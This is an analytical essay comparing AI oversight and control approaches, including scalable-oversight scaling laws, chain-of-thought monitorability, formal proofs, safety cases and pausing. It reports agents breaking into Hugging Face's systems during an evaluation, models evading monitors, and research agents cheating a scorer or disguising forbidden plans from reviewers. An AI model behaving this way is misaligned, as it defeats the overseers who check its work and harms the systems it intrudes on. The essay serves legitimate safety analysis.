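People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found, as with the prime factors of a large number. Oversight methods are meant to extend this advantage to harder questions. In one method, an overseer who can't judge a 500-page engineering plan has AI assistants break it into questions small enough for a person or a trusted weaker model to check.

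Another method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed in 2018. Two copies of a system argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one copy defends a false conclusion with a thousand steps of reasoning, the other only has to point out one wrong step, and the judge only has to check that step. In a small test, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it got 59.4% right. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one, it got 88.9% right.

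In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what happens as an overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated every model in both roles. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ratings, which are based on people's votes between models' answers. They used these lines to estimate an overseer's chance of success against a system 400 general points stronger (in chess, a player 400 points behind scores about 9%).

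| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a role-play | 9.4% |

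A judge who guessed at random would win half of all debates, so even the highest figure is hardly better than chance. The estimates generally get worse as the gap widens.

They already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each stage is easier, but all of them have to succeed. In a game where equally able players win equally often and general ratings carry over fully, an overseer rated 400 points below the model it checks wins 9% of the time in a single stage. If the gap is split into four stages of 100 points, the overseer wins each stage 36% of the time, but all four less than 2% of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one stage and 58% with two. So stages help only when catching a deception is easier than carrying it out.

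Some details are more encouraging. More capable models were better judges of debates but no more persuasive as debaters. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot. The estimates are also very uncertain, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, used models from 2025 or earlier, and extended straight lines fitted to simple games. A model that can describe a clever escape in a role-play might be unable to carry it out.

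Even if every small check works, somebody has to combine the results, and this is probably the weakest step. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that existing forms of debate and task-splitting have no good way to combine evidence when its errors are related. Suppose each of five tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five miss it in about one in 3,000 cases. If half of each test's misses come from a mistaken assumption they all share, all five miss it in about one in ten.

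### Losing sight of a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring has given overseers of today's models an unusual advantage, and recent events suggest that developers need it. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

The advantage is shrinking. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Astra was significantly harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

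Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a possible cause. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which data passes through the same layers of the network several times before the model writes anything, so part of the reasoning never appears in words. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. But if the design saves computing power, rivals have a commercial reason to copy it, even if it weakens oversight.

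OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told them to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can be both better behaved and harder to check. But the evidence of good behaviour comes from tests, and as monitoring gets worse, OpenAI will find it harder to tell a well-behaved model from one that recognises when it is being tested.

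### Proving that a system stays within bounds

A proof that a program has some desired property would make monitoring less important. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested letting a powerful but untrusted AI search for such a proof. People would then check the proof with a short program that is simple enough to trust, and the check would fail if the AI had cheated.

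In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, wrote that a guarantee of this kind needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI will keep to the specification in that model. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre asks for a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He notes that engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, such as that a person can shut them down. He hopes AI will help extend such proofs to the software around a model and perhaps to the model itself, which he admits is very ambitious.

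Formally verifying an advanced AI system would be ambitious, even compared with one of the best-known achievements in the field. In 2009, Australian researchers finished verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. A large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and training isn't designed to make them understandable to people.

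The weakest step is the model of the world, because a proof holds only in the world the model describes. A proof that a program never changes a protected part of a computer's memory assumes that the memory chips keep what the computer stores in them. In 2014 researchers showed that, on many chips, reading one row of memory over and over could change the contents of the next row, so a program could alter memory it had never written to. To prove that an AI's advice will harm nobody, engineers would have to model how people react to it, and people are much harder to model than memory chips. Proofs will probably be useful first for narrow matters, such as whether a shutdown switch works or whether a laboratory machine can produce a forbidden DNA sequence.

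### Predictors and services

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, would rather build a system that has no goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities, but would not choose actions to bring about an outcome. People could use it for research or to screen an AI agent's actions. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

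The limit on each action's risk would have to be very low. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, just within the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action that day is about 63%. The guard's risk estimates would also have to be accurate in situations unlike any in its training data.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes spreading superhuman ability across many services, each with a bounded task. Language translation, one of Drexler's examples, could become superhuman and draw on broad knowledge of the world without having any goal of affecting it. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any single machine rewriting itself. Drexler saw no compelling value in general-purpose agents. He accepted that his approach would ease the problem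 of controlling such agents but not solve it, and that people could use the services to build dangerous ones.

Developers have since put translation, programming and planning into single general models and sold them as agents. This shows that developers and customers cared more about other things than about safety, not that Drexler's services would have been less safe.

Other people can use a harness to turn Bengio's predictor or Drexler's set of services into an agent, which is also the main weakness of Aguirre's tools. Preventing people from doing so would itself be a form of capability restraint.

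### Having AI do the safety research

All these approaches have unsolved problems, and developers hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested this on ten known faults. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training).

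For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, devised training methods and tried them on an open-weight model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

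The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. But the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had one attempt each and no results to learn from. The methods also only partly fixed the faults. In two of the runs against sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

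In another trial, a weaker model worked on aligning a stronger one, as today's AI would have to do if people used it to align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. Sonnet raised the early version's score in an audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the two models are almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

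Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported as best came from an attempt with confirmed cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

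The agents could make progress because somebody had already worked out how to measure each fault. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, are more worried about questions without an answer key, such as whether a body of tests shows that the next model is safe. People often judge such questions badly. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model what the test is for. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but in AI safety research people might discover an error only after a dangerous system was in use. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

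Chen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that AI can help fix known faults, but only weak evidence that it can judge whether a more capable successor is safe. They think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get feedback on capability more easily. Half-hour trials would also miss any faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

### Whether safety measures could make things worse

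Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, that work of this kind might do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her get higher first, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

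1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up.

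Optimists reject the first premise. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and does 1 unit of harm. With them, a failure has probability *q* but does *H* units of harm. The measures are worthwhile if *q* × *H* is less than 1. If the later failure would be 100 times as bad, they have to bring its probability below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving this fast. Safety depends on fallible people, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could cause a disaster.

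Other critics reject the second premise, arguing that people can prepare to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing damage takes much more precision than causing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They make an exception for measures that both prevent damage and limit it, which they compare to handles fixed to a cliff that can keep a climber from falling or be grabbed on the way down.

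A third group objects that the argument considers only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they save it, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but they should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later disasters will happen whatever anyone does. But they doubt anyone can be that sure of an AI catastrophe, and they point out that AI that seems safe may attract more money and bring the catastrophe forward.

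The third premise looks the most doubtful, because many safety measures don't help AI become more capable. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may lead a developer to stop sooner. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *AI Safety* that the central measure safety advocates want is a pause. In the climbing analogy, the friend can also try to talk the climber down. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some kinds of AI research and limits on hardware among the policies their argument might support. So to the extent that the argument works, it supports restraint and counts against engineered control that developers use to justify building more capable systems.

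### Control and restraint compared

| | Capability restraint | Engineered control |
|---|---|---|
| What people must know beforehand | Roughly where the danger begins, so that they can stop well short of it | How to make a particular system safe, and how to tell whether they have succeeded |
| Who must comply | Everyone able to build a dangerous system | Everyone who builds or runs one |
| What one failure costs | Little if the forbidden system is still weak enough to stop, otherwise as much as a failure of control | Little with a weak system, possibly everything with a superhuman one |
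| How others can check success | By tracking chips and inspecting data centres, though research is easy to hide | By testing, monitoring and, for narrow properties, proof, though a system may behave differently in use |
| What competition does to it | Rewards whoever exceeds the limit | Rewards whoever skips costly precautions, but also rewards control that customers want |

People who argue against restraint usually overlook that if a careless developer can build a superintelligence nobody controls, the careful developers' engineering doesn't protect anyone from it. Competition and the spread of the technology therefore threaten engineered control as well as restraint. A rival may skip a safety method that takes three months, and people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The most careful developer might use its own controlled system to stop the others, but it would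 then be enforcing restraint on them, with the dangers of concentrated power.

Engineered control has a commercial advantage. Customers want agents that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so developers make money from some safety work and would do it without any agreement. Customers have less reason to pay for monitorability, because they may not notice when it gets worse.

Keeping AI less capable than people also requires less knowledge than controlling a superhuman system, because people can stop well below the dangerous level without understanding how to make such a system safe. This is the best argument for restraint while the science is immature. It weakens as engineers learn more, and it doesn't help once somebody has broken the limit.

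### Making further progress conditional

Developers can combine limits on capability with control by building or releasing a more capable system only after they have shown that they can control it. They could show this with a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Aviation, rail and nuclear power already use safety cases.

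The developer of a weak model might argue that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack, citing its failures in tests and explaining why the tests would have revealed the ability. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold. A developer that can't make that argument has to stop. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would work in much the same way, and the company did something similar informally when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

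Lee and colleagues explain why methods from older industries don't transfer easily to AI. Aircraft engineers write a specification, list the ways each part can fail and test the aircraft against both. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour changes with the wording of a request. The model's supplier may also update it without warning the company that uses it. A safety case for AI therefore needs continual revision.

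Making advanced systems controllable may also require many tests. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that a nuclear reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. A developer needs about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an AI system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. Computers can run that many, but the result means little if the tests are unrealistic or if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

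Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model of Carlsmith's to show why making advanced systems controllable depends on being able to pause. Safety research raises the level of capability a developer can handle safely, while other research raises the level its systems have reached. If the level reached is about to exceed the safe level, the developer has to pause. They add that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next arrives.

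They also describe the opposing view, that slowing AI down would slow alignment research too. Researchers need capable models as assistants and as subjects to study, because results from weaker models may not carry over. This is a good reason not to stop too early, but a weaker one once useful models exist. If a generation of models normally lasts six months, a one-year pause triples the time researchers have with it. Chen and colleagues' agents show that current models can already do some alignment research.

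A pause helps only if developers use it for safety research. OpenAI did something like this when it tightened security for Astra. It kept a significant number of training runs, evaluations and other jobs on hold until they met the new standard, and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems.

Restraint also means developers risk losing control less often. Engels and colleagues suppose that overseers have to bring each new generation of systems under control, and that a single failure is permanent. If the chance of failure is 1% each time and there are two generations a year, people have an even chance of still being in control after about 34 years. If it is 10%, that point comes after just over three years. One generation a year instead of two would double both periods, unless the larger step between generations made each one riskier.

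A long pause at one level of capability has diminishing returns. Researchers could use it to fix known faults and improve their tests, but some faults may appear only in more capable models. Small steps, with a safety case before each, would expose new faults while the systems were only slightly stronger than ones people had already learned to control. The agents that help with safety research can also help make models more capable, so a pause would have to allow one kind of research and forbid the other. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for other work.
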